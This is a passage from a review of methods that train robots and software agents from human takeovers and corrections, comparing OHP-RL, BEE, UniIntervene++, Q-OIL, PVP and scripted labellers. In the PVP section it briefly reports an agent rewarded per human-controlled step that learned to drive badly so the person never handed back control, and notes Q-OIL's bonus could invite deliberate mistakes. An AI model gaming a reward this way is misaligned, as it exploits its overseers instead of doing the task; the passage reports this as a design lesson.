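Two systems from 2026 drop the assumption that every correction is good. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a takeover as a sign that the person's action was preferable to the one the agent was about to take, but not necessarily the best one. Training moves the agent towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. Unlike Amin and colleagues, they train a small network for each task.

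How hard training pushes depends on the Q-values. For each correction, the program compares the person's action with what the agent would do now, and aims for a weight of

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_{\text{human}}-Q_{\text{agent}})}}$$

If the person's action has a Q-value of 0.9 and the agent's has 0.2, the target weight is 0.67. Once the agent has found a better action and the two values are reversed, the weight drops to 0.33. An old correction therefore loses influence, but its weight never reaches zero.

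Mo and colleagues tested this on pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a small sandbag. They compared their agents with HIL-SERL and with SiLRI, a method that partly imitates corrections and adjusts how strongly it does so in each situation. In unassisted attempts, their agents succeeded 100% of the time at pressing the bell, compared with 98% for HIL-SERL and 100% for SiLRI. They succeeded 70% of the time at pushing the ball, compared with 36% for HIL-SERL and 46% for SiLRI, and 68% of the time at moving the sandbag, compared with 16% and 66%.

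In a sandbag test with less precise corrections, the labeller only moved the arm somewhere safe instead of guiding it back towards the right path. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. OHP-RL's preference approach seems less affected by imprecise corrections, but the test covered only one task and one kind of imprecision.

BEE looks for variation within each correction. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start from a pretrained vision-language-action model and leave it unchanged. A small network adjusts the movements the model proposes. Another network, trained on takeovers, predicts how a person would change each proposal and how much those changes vary for each joint of the arm. The program then measures how far the agent's action strays from the predicted correction:

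$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is one of the $D$ numbers that make up the agent's action, $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted correction, and $\sigma_i$ is how much people's corrections to that number typically vary. The agent is trained to keep $\rho$ below a limit. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 for the shoulder and 0.3 for the wrist, the same deviation counts nine times as much at the shoulder. The agent therefore stays close to the predicted correction where people's corrections are consistent and is influenced more by the reward where they vary.

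When the robot learned to plug in a phone charger, people's corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. This could mean that the joint's exact angle didn't matter, or that people found the joint hard to control. BEE loosens the limit in both cases, which is sensible if good movements earn more reward than bad ones.

Different labellers could cause more trouble because, if they steer around an obstacle on opposite sides, the predicted correction will be an average that suits neither. The looser limit only gives the agent room to move away from that average. Zhao and colleagues name multiple labellers as a next step and note that the estimates are less reliable where there are few corrections.

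The main comparison was with RLT, another way of training a small network on top of the same unchanged model. Success rates come from tests without human help, and takeover rates come from training.

| Task | Success before training | RLT success | RLT takeover rate | BEE success | BEE takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 22.5% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hang up snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 62.1% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
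| Align cloth on frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Place bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 26.2% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

Both methods had the same number of robot attempts, including about 20 that people had corrected in advance, but the amount of human time could still differ. In the snack task, people controlled more than three times as large a share of training steps for RLT as for BEE, so BEE did better with less human control. RLT eventually reached 96.7% on the phone charger task, but needed about three times as much training data.

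### Replacing most of the takeovers

Even with BEE, people controlled an average of 30.5% of the steps. Lin and colleagues cut this to 0.77% in UniIntervene++ by automating most interventions. At regular points, a learned scheduler gives control of the arm to the agent, a controller that steers the arm back towards a recorded successful demonstration, or a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns to choose among them using the task reward minus a small penalty for using help.

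A scheduler like this could end up always using the helpers, so that the agent never tries the task alone. To prevent this, the program sometimes switches off the automated help for a short period and checks how far the agent gets. If the agent keeps passing these checks, the periods get longer.

Over five tasks, the agents succeeded in 89.67% of unassisted attempts, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, a difference of 18 successes in 300 attempts. The difference in human control was far larger. The longest training run, for moving a ring, took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for 0.30% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate for the same task, a person would have controlled it for about 51 minutes.

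But the robots received help, automated or human, on 56.04% of steps, slightly more than the 54.03% on which people helped under HIL-SERL. The ring-moving agent did become more independent. Its own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Some of the human work now happens before training, when someone has to record a successful demonstration and write the task-specific program. The takeover rate doesn't include the hours spent writing that program. When Lin and colleagues removed it in two tasks but kept the rest of the automated help, the agents never succeeded.

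The human supervisor had to override the robot mostly early in training, when it was still likely to get into unsafe positions. If the supervisor has to watch all 131 minutes to steer for 24 seconds, the job is less physical but may be harder to do attentively, and each takeover requires more watching time, as in the labour-cost formula from the Atari study.

### What a falling takeover rate means

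HIL-SERL produced very different takeover rates when other teams used it as a baseline.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Unassisted success | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Twelve skills | 100% on each | Zero by the end of training |
| Lin and colleagues | Five tasks | 84% on average | 54% averaged over training |
| Zhao and colleagues | Snack packet and bowl | 0% on both | Over 90% |

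These results are compatible. Luo, Xu and colleagues emphasise the takeover rate at the end of training, while Lin and colleagues average it over the whole run, including the early stage when the agent could do very little. Zhao and colleagues gave HIL-SERL only 90 attempts at the snack task and 45 at the bowl task. They say this was far too few for a method that doesn't start from a pretrained robot model, so their results are weak evidence of how good HIL-SERL is. The table shows that a takeover rate depends heavily on the task, the amount of training and the period over which it is measured.

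The share of human control also depends on the labeller. In *I3L*, one labeller's share in the first round was about twice that of the other two. That ratio is larger than the one between RLT (49.0% on average) and BEE (30.5%). The papers on HIL-SERL, OHP-RL, BEE and UniIntervene++ don't report how many people performed the takeovers or how closely they agreed. A difference between a patient labeller and a cautious one could therefore be mistaken for a difference between methods.

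A labeller can also start stepping in less often even though the robot has not improved. Suppose a robot gets into trouble in 20 of every 100 attempts, and the labeller steps in for 18 of them. Two hours later the robot gets into trouble just as often, but the labeller is tired, or has learned that the robot sometimes recovers, and steps in for only nine. The log then shows half as many takeovers. In HIL-SERL, the researchers deliberately took over less often as the agent improved.

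Takeover rates can also understate a robot's improvement. The shape-placing experiment suggested that people hold a good robot to a higher standard. If labellers become stricter as a robot improves, its takeover rate will fall more slowly than its mistakes do.

Unassisted tests avoid much of this problem and are the best evidence that these agents improved. HIL-SERL's takeover rate fell to zero, and its agents then succeeded 100 times out of 100 without help. Success rates recorded during training are less reliable because they include attempts that a person rescued. Luo, Xu and colleagues make this point about their HG-DAgger agents, whose training curves probably overstate how well the agents could do alone.

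The takeover rate can be misleading by itself. A DAgger agent used as a baseline for BEE had a takeover rate of 7.8% while learning to plug in the phone charger, lower than BEE's 12.2%. But it performed worse than BEE's agent without assistance, succeeding in 63.3% of attempts, down from 90% before training. Zhao and colleagues caution that these takeover rates are not directly comparable between methods.

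A takeover rate is ambiguous when people share control with the robot, as in BlenDAgger, even if the labeller's standards stay the same. A log could cover more of the work by recording how long someone had to be present, how long they spent resetting the scene and how much preparation each task needed. To check whether the labeller had become more tolerant, researchers could occasionally switch back to an earlier version of the agent without telling the labeller. If the labeller took over less often than when they first worked with that version, part of the fall in takeovers came from a change in the labeller.

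## Whether scripted labellers behave like real ones

Training a robot under a person's supervision takes hours, so researchers often develop takeover methods with scripted labellers and bring in people only at the end. Each script needs one rule for when to take over and another for what to do next. If people follow different rules, a method that works well with the script may fail with them.

### Common rules for stepping in

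The simplest script takes over at random, with the same probability at every step. This assumes that the timing of a takeover is unrelated to how well the agent is doing.

Another script takes over when the agent's current action is poor. In the version that Luo, Dong and colleagues used to test RLIF, a reference network estimates the Q-values of the agent's action and of the action the labeller would take. If the labeller's action is better by more than a set margin, the script takes over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise about 5%. With a margin of 0.1, for example, it nearly always steps in when the agent's action is worth 0.6 and the labeller's 0.8. The script assumes that people judge each action without regard to what came before. The reference network can be better than the policy that makes the corrections, so the script can represent a person who notices mistakes but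 can't fix them well.

RLIF learns from when the labeller steps in, so its results depend heavily on how the script decides to do so. In one test, agents had to turn a pen in a simulated hand, on a scale where a strong reference player scores 100. RLIF's agents averaged 78 when the script judged their actions to decide when to step in, but 35 when it stepped in at random. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, averaged 54 with a script that stepped in when the agent's action was far from the labeller's, and 38 with a random one. RLIF therefore did much better than HG-DAgger with the non-random scripts and slightly worse with the random ones, though the random scripts may have stepped in at different rates for the two methods.

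Luo, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not match how real labellers behave. They also trained a real robot with a human labeller, and after about 20 minutes it could insert a peg every time. This shows that RLIF can work with a person, but it doesn't show whether that person followed the rule.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, used a probabilistic choice rule instead of a fixed margin:

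$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\left(Q_{\text{labeller}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c\right)$$

$Q_{\text{labeller}}$ is the value of the action the labeller would take, $Q_{\text{expected}}$ is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. The function $\Phi$ turns $Q_{\text{labeller}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c$ into a probability, which is 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 16% for −1. If the labeller's action is worth 3, they expect the robot's to be worth 1 on average, and the effort is 1, they step in 84% of the time. If the effort rises to 3, that falls to 16%. The rule also implies that someone would be more likely to stop a robot from hitting a glass jar than a plastic one, because more is at stake.

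The formula assumes that people weigh the benefit of a takeover against the effort, predict the robot's behaviour accurately and consider only the present situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık name the last two as limitations, since people may wait to see how a failure develops before taking over. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* offers a little evidence that effort matters. People who pushed the arm harder tended to correct it more precisely, but the relationship was weak, and it doesn't show whether effort affects the decision to correct a robot.

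MILE also uses the formula to learn from the times when the labeller doesn't step in, since the robot's action was then probably good enough. It matched or beat the other methods in simulation, but the scripted labellers took over according to the same formula MILE used to interpret them. This gave it an advantage it could lose with real people.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise a real robot that had to put a block through a matching hole. Their formula predicted when people would intervene better than either a network trained on earlier rounds or a constant guess that nobody would. The constant guess is a weak baseline, because people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time.

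### Eight people and a simulated arm

*Q-OIL* tested these assumptions against a larger set of takeovers. Eight participants each supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse while the robot trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

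The researchers trained a reference policy for each task to judge what people did. They estimated $V^*(s)$, the value of a situation if that policy acted from there. Because the only reward came at the end of the task, this value roughly measures the distance to success. With a discount of 0.99, a situation 50 steps from success is worth 0.61, and one 100 steps away is worth 0.37.

For all eight participants, the robot's progress, measured by $V^*$, had typically levelled off or fallen before they took over. The value of the robot's action relative to the best one was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. It should have been lower at takeovers if people were reacting to single bad actions.

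Novices in the tunnel experiment by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues also said they stepped in because the robot stalled or returned to areas it had already explored, although the researchers had designed the failures so that the robot got stuck.

The Q-OIL finding may partly reflect the instructions. According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, they would have taken over when progress stalled. A simulated arm also can't hurt anyone, so participants risked little by waiting to see whether it recovered.

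### How poor the corrections were

The researchers scored each human action by dividing the estimated number of steps left in the task after it by the number left after the best action. The reference policy scores 1 by definition. People averaged 1.91 when demonstrating the whole task and 3.16 during takeovers. If the best action would leave 20 steps, an action scoring 3.16 would leave about 63.

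They also scored whole takeovers by how much closer the robot got to success per step. For example, a 20-step takeover that brings it from 100 steps away to 90 scores 0.5. 83.0% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success than before. Still, every participant improved on the robot's own actions in more than half of their corrections.

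These figures depend on the reference policy's value estimates, which are most reliable for actions like those the policy tried in training. The network that produces the estimates may underrate good actions unlike those. For example, if the policy learned to grasp a can from the right, a person who grasps it from the left may finish just as quickly, but the network was trained on few grasps from the left and could score them poorly.

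The study contains a hint of this problem. People's corrections also scored lower than the trained agents' actions, although both had success rates of roughly 70% to 80%. The researchers suggest that people and agents had found different solutions, such as grasping from different sides. If so, some low-scoring corrections may have been good corrections towards another solution.

The average of 3.16 may also exaggerate the typical error. Near the goal, an action that leaves eight steps instead of two scores 4, although it wastes only six steps. Takeovers also start when the robot is in trouble, so people may have faced harder situations than in the demonstrations.

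A more direct test would be to let the reference policy finish the task from the end of each takeover and count the steps. Even without that test, people's corrections are unlikely to have been close to optimal, because they were steering an arm with a mouse and two camera views, even though these participants already had experience of remote control.

### A script based on progress

The researchers then built a script that looks back over the last $k$ steps and measures how much the value of the situation has changed:

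$$\text{progress} = V^*(\text{now}) - V^*(k\text{ steps earlier})$$

The chance of a takeover depends on whether this progress is below a threshold, $\delta$.

The window $k$ and the threshold $\delta$ are the combination, out of many tried, that best predicted people's takeovers. The window is nine steps and the threshold is −0.158, with a 60% chance of a takeover below the threshold and a lower chance above it. The same settings apply to every task and person.

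With a threshold of −0.158, the value has to fall noticeably to meet the condition. A robot 50 steps from success would have to end up about 80 steps away within nine steps, for instance by dropping the can. A robot that stands still doesn't meet the condition, because its value doesn't change. In practice, the script therefore responds mainly to the robot moving further from success, although the researchers describe it as responding to stalled progress.

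The table shows how well three scripts predicted takeovers in data the researchers had set aside. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of takeovers that the script predicted.

| Script | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

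The progress script is the best of the three but still predicts poorly. The random script's precision implies that people took over at about 84 of every 1,000 moments. Over the same number of moments, the progress script would predict about 291 takeovers, roughly three and a half times as many. About 51 of those predictions would be correct, and the script would miss the other 33 takeovers that people made.

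When the script takes over, a partly trained agent with a success rate of about 50% to 70% makes the correction. The script copies its takeover lengths from the human data but leaves out the longest quarter, so it is less useful for studying long takeovers, which the HIL-SERL researchers warned can make training unstable.

### The same ranking as four real people

A script that can't predict individual takeovers may still show which learning method works best. To test this, four people supervised six methods on two of the tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. The methods were Q-OIL, a version of Q-OIL that doesn't copy corrections, reinforcement learning combined with copying, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with each script.

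The progress script produced the same ranking of the six methods as people did, a Spearman rank correlation of 1. This measure compares two orderings and is −1 if one reverses the other. Swapping two neighbouring methods would reduce it only to 0.94. The other two scripts matched people less well. HIL-SERL did better with the script that took over at random and worse with the one that judged single actions, which favoured HG-DAgger.

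A random ordering of the six methods would match the human one only 0.14% of the time (1 in 720), but the methods are not independent. Two are versions of Q-OIL, and a third, reinforcement learning with copying, is Q-OIL with its bonus set to zero. If any sensible script would rank these three above the rest, only 36 orderings would be possible, and the chance of a perfect match by luck would be almost 3%.

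The human ranking is also uncertain. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available, so small differences may have decided which came last. With four different people, some methods might have changed places, and the script's correlation would no longer be perfect.

The correlation also depends only on how the methods rank. It would still be 1 if the best method led by two percentage points with people and by 40 with the script, or if the script stepped in far more often than people did. The test is good evidence that the progress script is a better stand-in for people than the other two scripts when comparing these six methods on these tasks. It is weak evidence that this holds for other tasks, and it provides no evidence that the script can predict workload.

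The disagreement between the scripts may be the more general result. Two researchers who tested HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger could reach different conclusions if each used only one script and the scripts differed.

### A bonus for corrected steps

If corrections often help but are seldom the best possible, an agent should try them without having to copy them. The Q-OIL method encourages this by adding a small bonus, 0.025 in most of the experiments, to the reward for every step under human control.

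In ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonuses from a takeover would also raise the values of the actions that led to it. With a discount of 0.99, the bonuses from a 20-step takeover add up to about 0.46, while finishing the task earns 1. The mistake that caused the takeover would get credit for most of those bonuses, so the agent could learn to make mistakes that trigger takeovers.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. The first, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns only from the task reward. The agent chooses its actions with the second, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, which it trains towards

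$$r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus (zero if the agent was in control), and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The estimate of future reward excludes bonuses, so a corrected step gains 0.025 and the mistake before it gains nothing. The agent also copies corrections to a small extent. As takeovers become rarer, corrected steps make up less of its data and the bonus has less effect.

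In simulation, this version performed steadily with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew. In a small grid world, the single-estimate version spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to the goal.

With the four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers than the other methods. One person then supervised a real arm as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. These results matter more than the simulated ones because the researchers had designed the method and the script around the same observations.

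They also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained models that control a two-armed robot. The table compares it with reinforcement learning plus copying, the strongest alternative.

| Task | Method | Full successes | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bottle in side pocket of backpack | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
| | Alternative | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from test tube | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |
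| | Alternative | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |

In the backpack task, people took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the alternative. The share of steps under human control was only 28% lower with Q-OIL, so the average takeover lasted about 50% longer if the two runs were equally long. Counting takeovers alone would therefore exaggerate the reduction in human workload. The difference in coffee pouring is only four attempts, which could be due to chance.

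### Scripted and human preferences

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) similarly compared scripted labellers with people, but for preferences. More than 2,000 people watched pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged figure and chose the better attempt at standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice was used. The scripted labeller always chose the clip with the higher score on the task's reward function.

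The table shows how often the two sources agreed in the first round of feedback and how well the agents trained on each one performed, where 1 is the performance of an agent trained directly on the reward. The last round of feedback came at step 190,000 of 500,000.

| Task | Same choice in first round | Before last round: people / script | After last round: people / script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
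| Walk | 75% | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

As with the progress script, results were similar at first despite poor agreement on individual labels, but they diverged later. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal. But they scored the agents with the same reward function that the script used to choose its labels, so an agent that learned a different way of walking would lose points. The agent that people trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times.

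The majority choice of 50 people is also much more consistent than the choices of the single labeller who usually corrects a robot, so scripts could match an individual less closely than they match the majority.

### Which scripted results are at risk

Results for methods that learn from the timing of takeovers, such as RLIF and MILE, depend most on how closely the script matches real labellers, because the script determines that timing. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes avoiding takeovers as a constraint on which policies an agent can learn. A robot that never moves satisfies this constraint if the labeller steps in only to prevent collisions, but not if the labeller also steps in when progress stalls. A script with the wrong rule for when to step in can therefore make a method look better or worse at learning the task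 than it would be with people.

Scripted labellers that give near-perfect corrections can make methods that copy those corrections look better than they would with real people. In Q-OIL's simulations, HG-DAgger was competitive when the scripted labeller always succeeded at the task. When the labeller succeeded only 42% to 58% of the time, the copying methods fell behind and Q-OIL had its largest lead. ICoPro's scripted labeller marks recordings, so its results are less exposed to timing errors, but they still depend on the script finding the worst mistake in every clip.

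Scripts also can't show how much help people would give, because researchers choose the rate. Korkmaz and Bıyık, for example, adjusted the effort cost $c$ to keep takeovers below 30% in their simulations. A falling takeover rate during a scripted run shows that the agent is meeting the script's fixed standard more often, but people's standards may change.

Findings about the learning process are safer to apply to real labellers. The bonus in Q-OIL would spread backwards through a single value estimate whether a person or a script took over, although the size of the effect would depend on how often and for how long they did so. Rankings are also safer to apply if they hold under random, action-based and progress-based scripts, with both strong and weak corrections. Checking this takes computer time but no extra work from people.

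## How far results from simple games carry over to other tasks

Most detailed measurements of corrective feedback come from games and simulators, because a crash there does no damage. Whether those measurements apply to a real robot or a coding assistant depends on what has to carry over.

### Three meanings of generalisation

A trained agent generalises if it can handle situations it did not meet in training, such as a driving agent on an unfamiliar road. A training method generalises if it also produces good agents in another domain, such as walking robots after a driving simulator. A finding about people generalises if labellers need about as much time, or disagree about as often, in the new domain as in the old one.

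Researchers need separate evidence to show that an agent works in new conditions, that its training method works on other tasks, and that people's effort and agreement stay the same. An agent may drive well on new roads although nobody has tried its training method on a robot. The method may then work on the robot but need ten times as many corrections from the labeller. Researchers usually test the agent or the method, and rarely check whether people's effort or agreement changes.

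### What changes outside a simple game

In Pong, a labeller chooses among six actions. Someone correcting a car also has to choose how sharply to steer, and someone correcting a humanoid robot has to control many joints at once, so their corrections can contain mistakes. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, therefore treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples.

Tasks also differ in how much time a person has to judge an action. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, tested one method in a grid world and in driving simulators. In the grid world, the screen showed the agent's next action, so the person could judge it before deciding whether to take over. In the driving simulators, the agent made 10 or 30 decisions per second, which left no time for this. A coding agent can wait before every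 command, which gives a person time to review it.

A game also restarts in a moment, whereas someone has to put a robot's cable back by hand. Some software actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people sometimes stopped an agent before it had done anything wrong, to avoid a mistake they could not reverse, and a log would record this the same way as any other takeover.

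Mistakes can also take longer to show. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed attempts by agents that work through typed commands. In half of them, the decisive error had happened by step 7. The attempts became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16, so someone who waited for it would typically step in about four steps too late.

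In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the right correction was always "up". A programming bug may have several good fixes, and the right purchase depends on the buyer. In the web study, people often did not say which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent choosing one, so their correction added a new requirement.

The skill a labeller needs also varies. ICoPro's labellers needed only brief instructions, while Peng, Mo and colleagues required theirs to have a driving licence and experience with video games. Correcting a change to a large program takes a programmer, but some software tasks need no expertise. In *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate a computer screen, the corrections that rescued failed attempts required only the information on the screen.

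Other tasks differ from games in more than difficulty. Labellers have more time to think in software tasks than in driving, but some errors are much harder to see.

### Proxy value propagation in four simulated worlds

Proxy value propagation, or PVP, dates from 2023 and trains an agent from takeovers without any reward. The labeller watches the agent and holds down a button to take control. During a takeover, the program records both the person's action and the one the agent would have taken. Training then pushes the Q-value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the agent's action towards −1, by reducing

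$$\left[Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-1\right]^2+\left[Q(s,a_{\text{agent}})+1\right]^2$$

Suppose the agent selects speeding up, which has a Q-value of 0.6, but the person brakes, which has a Q-value of 0.2. The error is 0.8² + 1.6² = 3.2. Training raises the value of braking and lowers that of speeding up until braking has the higher value.

These numbers are proxies because they represent what the person wants rather than estimate a real reward. Training also moves the Q-value of every recorded action towards 0.99 times the best Q-value one step later, to spread the proxy values to situations where nobody took over. When Peng, Mo and colleagues switched off this spreading in one driving simulator, the agent's success rate fell from 86% to 22%.

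A simpler design gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful because it could get the most reward by driving so badly that the person never gave back control. The bonus in *Q-OIL* creates a similar incentive unless the program excludes it from the estimate of future reward.

Each training batch draws half its steps from takeovers, so the agent doesn't forget skills it was shown only briefly, such as pulling away at the start of a drive. The agent also never acts at random, because participants found jittery agents exhausting to supervise. In the driving simulator CARLA, a version with random actions used 12,300 human steps instead of 6,600, and its success rate was 20% instead of 73%.

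Five college students took part. Before the main experiments, they practised in every environment and with every control device until they had succeeded at least ten times. The table shows the driving results. Human time is the number of steps under human control divided by the simulator's decisions per second.

| Simulator and device | Share of steps under human control | Human time | Success in unassisted tests |
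|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, keyboard | 37% | 24 minutes | 86% |
| MetaDrive, steering wheel | 26% | 17 minutes | 81% |
| MetaDrive, gamepad | 19% | 12 minutes | 92% |
| CARLA, steering wheel | 28% | 11 minutes | 73% |
| Grand Theft Auto V, keyboard | 6% | 40 seconds | Reported as solved |

Training took about an hour in MetaDrive, under half an hour in CARLA and 16 minutes in Grand Theft Auto V. In the grid world, where the agent had to open a door between two rooms, PVP learned the task and ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

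The MetaDrive agents were trained on 50 road layouts and tested on 50 others, so their scores show that they could handle new roads. The CARLA agent was trained and tested in the same town, so its 73% is weaker evidence of that ability. The researchers report results for the best version of each agent saved during training, which somewhat inflates the scores.

The PVP method carried over well to MetaDrive and CARLA, where it had a higher success rate than three other methods that learn from takeovers. With the keyboard in MetaDrive, HG-DAgger reached 5%, Intervention Weighted Regression 47%, and HACO, an earlier method that also learns without a reward, 14%. But the results for these three methods include no measure of spread, which suggests that each comes from a single run.

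The saving in human effort carried over less well. In MetaDrive, PVP used 14,600 human steps, fewer than any of the other three methods. In CARLA, it used 6,600, more than Intervention Weighted Regression (5,700) or HACO (4,800). PVP still trained a better agent than those two methods in CARLA, but it needed more human effort to do so, which tests in MetaDrive alone would not have shown.

Participants also rated how relaxed they felt during training, from 1 to 5. PVP scored 4.7, Intervention Weighted Regression 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. With five participants, the gap between the top two is weak evidence of a real difference.

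PVP assumes that the labeller pays attention throughout and drives well. Peng, Mo and colleagues give a bound that shows what happens when this fails. During training, the share of steps on which the car does something the person doesn't want is at most

$$\kappa+\varepsilon\psi$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of steps on which the agent does something unwanted and the person doesn't step in, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the person's own action is unwanted, and $\psi$ is the takeover rate. With values of 1%, 2% and 30%, the bound is 1.6%. If mistakes become harder to notice and $\kappa$ rises to 5%, the bound rises to 5.6%, even if the person steers as well as before. Delayed errors, like those of coding agents, would therefore weaken this guarantee more than clumsy corrections would.

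### From simulated cars to real robots

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Their main change was to train the agent to copy the person's actions directly, in addition to adjusting Q-values, which keeps its behaviour close to what the person demonstrated.

The setting changed more. The robots chose a forward speed and a turning speed only five times per second, and their built-in controllers ran the motors. The agent received the last five observations together, which covered the past second. The labeller took over with a joystick.

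In one task, the delivery robot learned from colour and depth images to move along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people. In the other, both robots learned to follow a person around an empty car park at a distance of about four metres. A separate program found the person in the camera image and gave the agent only the position and size of a box around them.

Each training run was 2,000 steps long and took less than 15 minutes in total, including about seven minutes of supervision. The baseline was behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. Each figure in the table comes from 20 attempts.

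| Test | Behaviour cloning | Extended PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: clear path | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: person walking nearby | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, delivery robot: sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Following, four-legged robot: sudden stop | 80% | 100% |
| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

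The sharp turn was new to the robot, since the person it followed never made one during training, but the robot had probably already faced the hard part, which is losing sight of the person. Peng, Liu and Zhou explain that this sometimes happened in training and the labeller steered the robot back, whereas the cloned robot had hardly any examples of losing someone. DAgger had the same advantage in the kart game.

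These tests show that learning from takeovers can work quickly on real robots, but not that the new copying step was necessary, because the researchers ran neither the original PVP nor any other takeover method on the robots. They made that comparison in MetaDrive, where the new version needed less intervention than PVP, but a script intervened instead of a person. It took over whenever a trained driving agent would have chosen the learner's action with a probability below 5%.

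The difference between seven minutes for the robots and an hour for the simulated cars doesn't show that robots need less human time, because following one person across an empty car park is much simpler than driving through heavy traffic. Peng, Liu and Zhou don't report how many people acted as labellers or what share of the steps they controlled, so the human workload in the robot tasks can't be compared with the 6% to 37% in the simulators.

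### The same idea with sparse corrections

Jiang and colleagues adapted PVP as a baseline for ICoPro. With the larger label budgets, it scored lower in all seven of the harder Atari games than an agent that only imitated the same corrections. In Seaquest it scored 636 against 790, and in Hero 8,503 against 13,259. When PVP also received the game's reward, its score rose in some games and fell in others.

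Jiang and colleagues blame the fixed targets of +1 and −1, which can't adjust to the size of the rewards in different games. This could explain why the version that received a reward did badly, but not why the version without one did too, since it had no reward for the targets to conflict with.

The adaptation also changed the human feedback PVP learned from. In the simulators, people controlled between 6% and 37% of the steps, whereas ICoPro's corrections cover at most 0.8% of the steps in Atari. During a takeover, the car carries out the person's action and the program records what follows, but a correction marked on a recording doesn't show what the corrected action would have led to. PVP also treats a step without a takeover as one that a person watched and accepted, although ICoPro's labeller never sees most of the steps.

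As in Atari, the adapted PVP did worse than ICoPro in highway driving, on both crashes and distance travelled, although the original PVP did well at driving. Its weaker results are therefore more likely due to the change from takeovers to sparse, marked corrections than to Atari itself.

RLIF, which learns from the timing of takeovers, learned nothing after a similar adaptation. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the sparse corrections and left RLIF out of their main comparison, but kept PVP. Their results are good evidence that PVP's targets don't suit a small number of marked corrections, but they don't show how PVP would perform in Atari with a person taking over live.

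### Corrections for software agents

During training, people also correct software agents that use a language model to turn a written request into actions such as typing commands, editing files or clicking on a screen. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which a computer-using agent proposes several actions at each step, with its reasoning. A labeller accepts one of these or supplies better reasoning and a better action, which takes effect at once. The system adds the resulting records to the data for supervised training, which comes before reinforcement learning.

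As in DAgger, the data cover situations that the current agent gets into. But the labeller has to make a decision at every step, which is more work per step than watching and occasionally taking over. The labeller may also have to supply reasoning. In a pilot study for a separate collection of demonstrations, people who tried to add their reasoning to recorded actions afterwards found it almost impossible to reconstruct what they had been thinking. The developers then had people speak their thoughts aloud as they worked. The developers' account of the correction system gives no hours, number of labellers or agreement figures.

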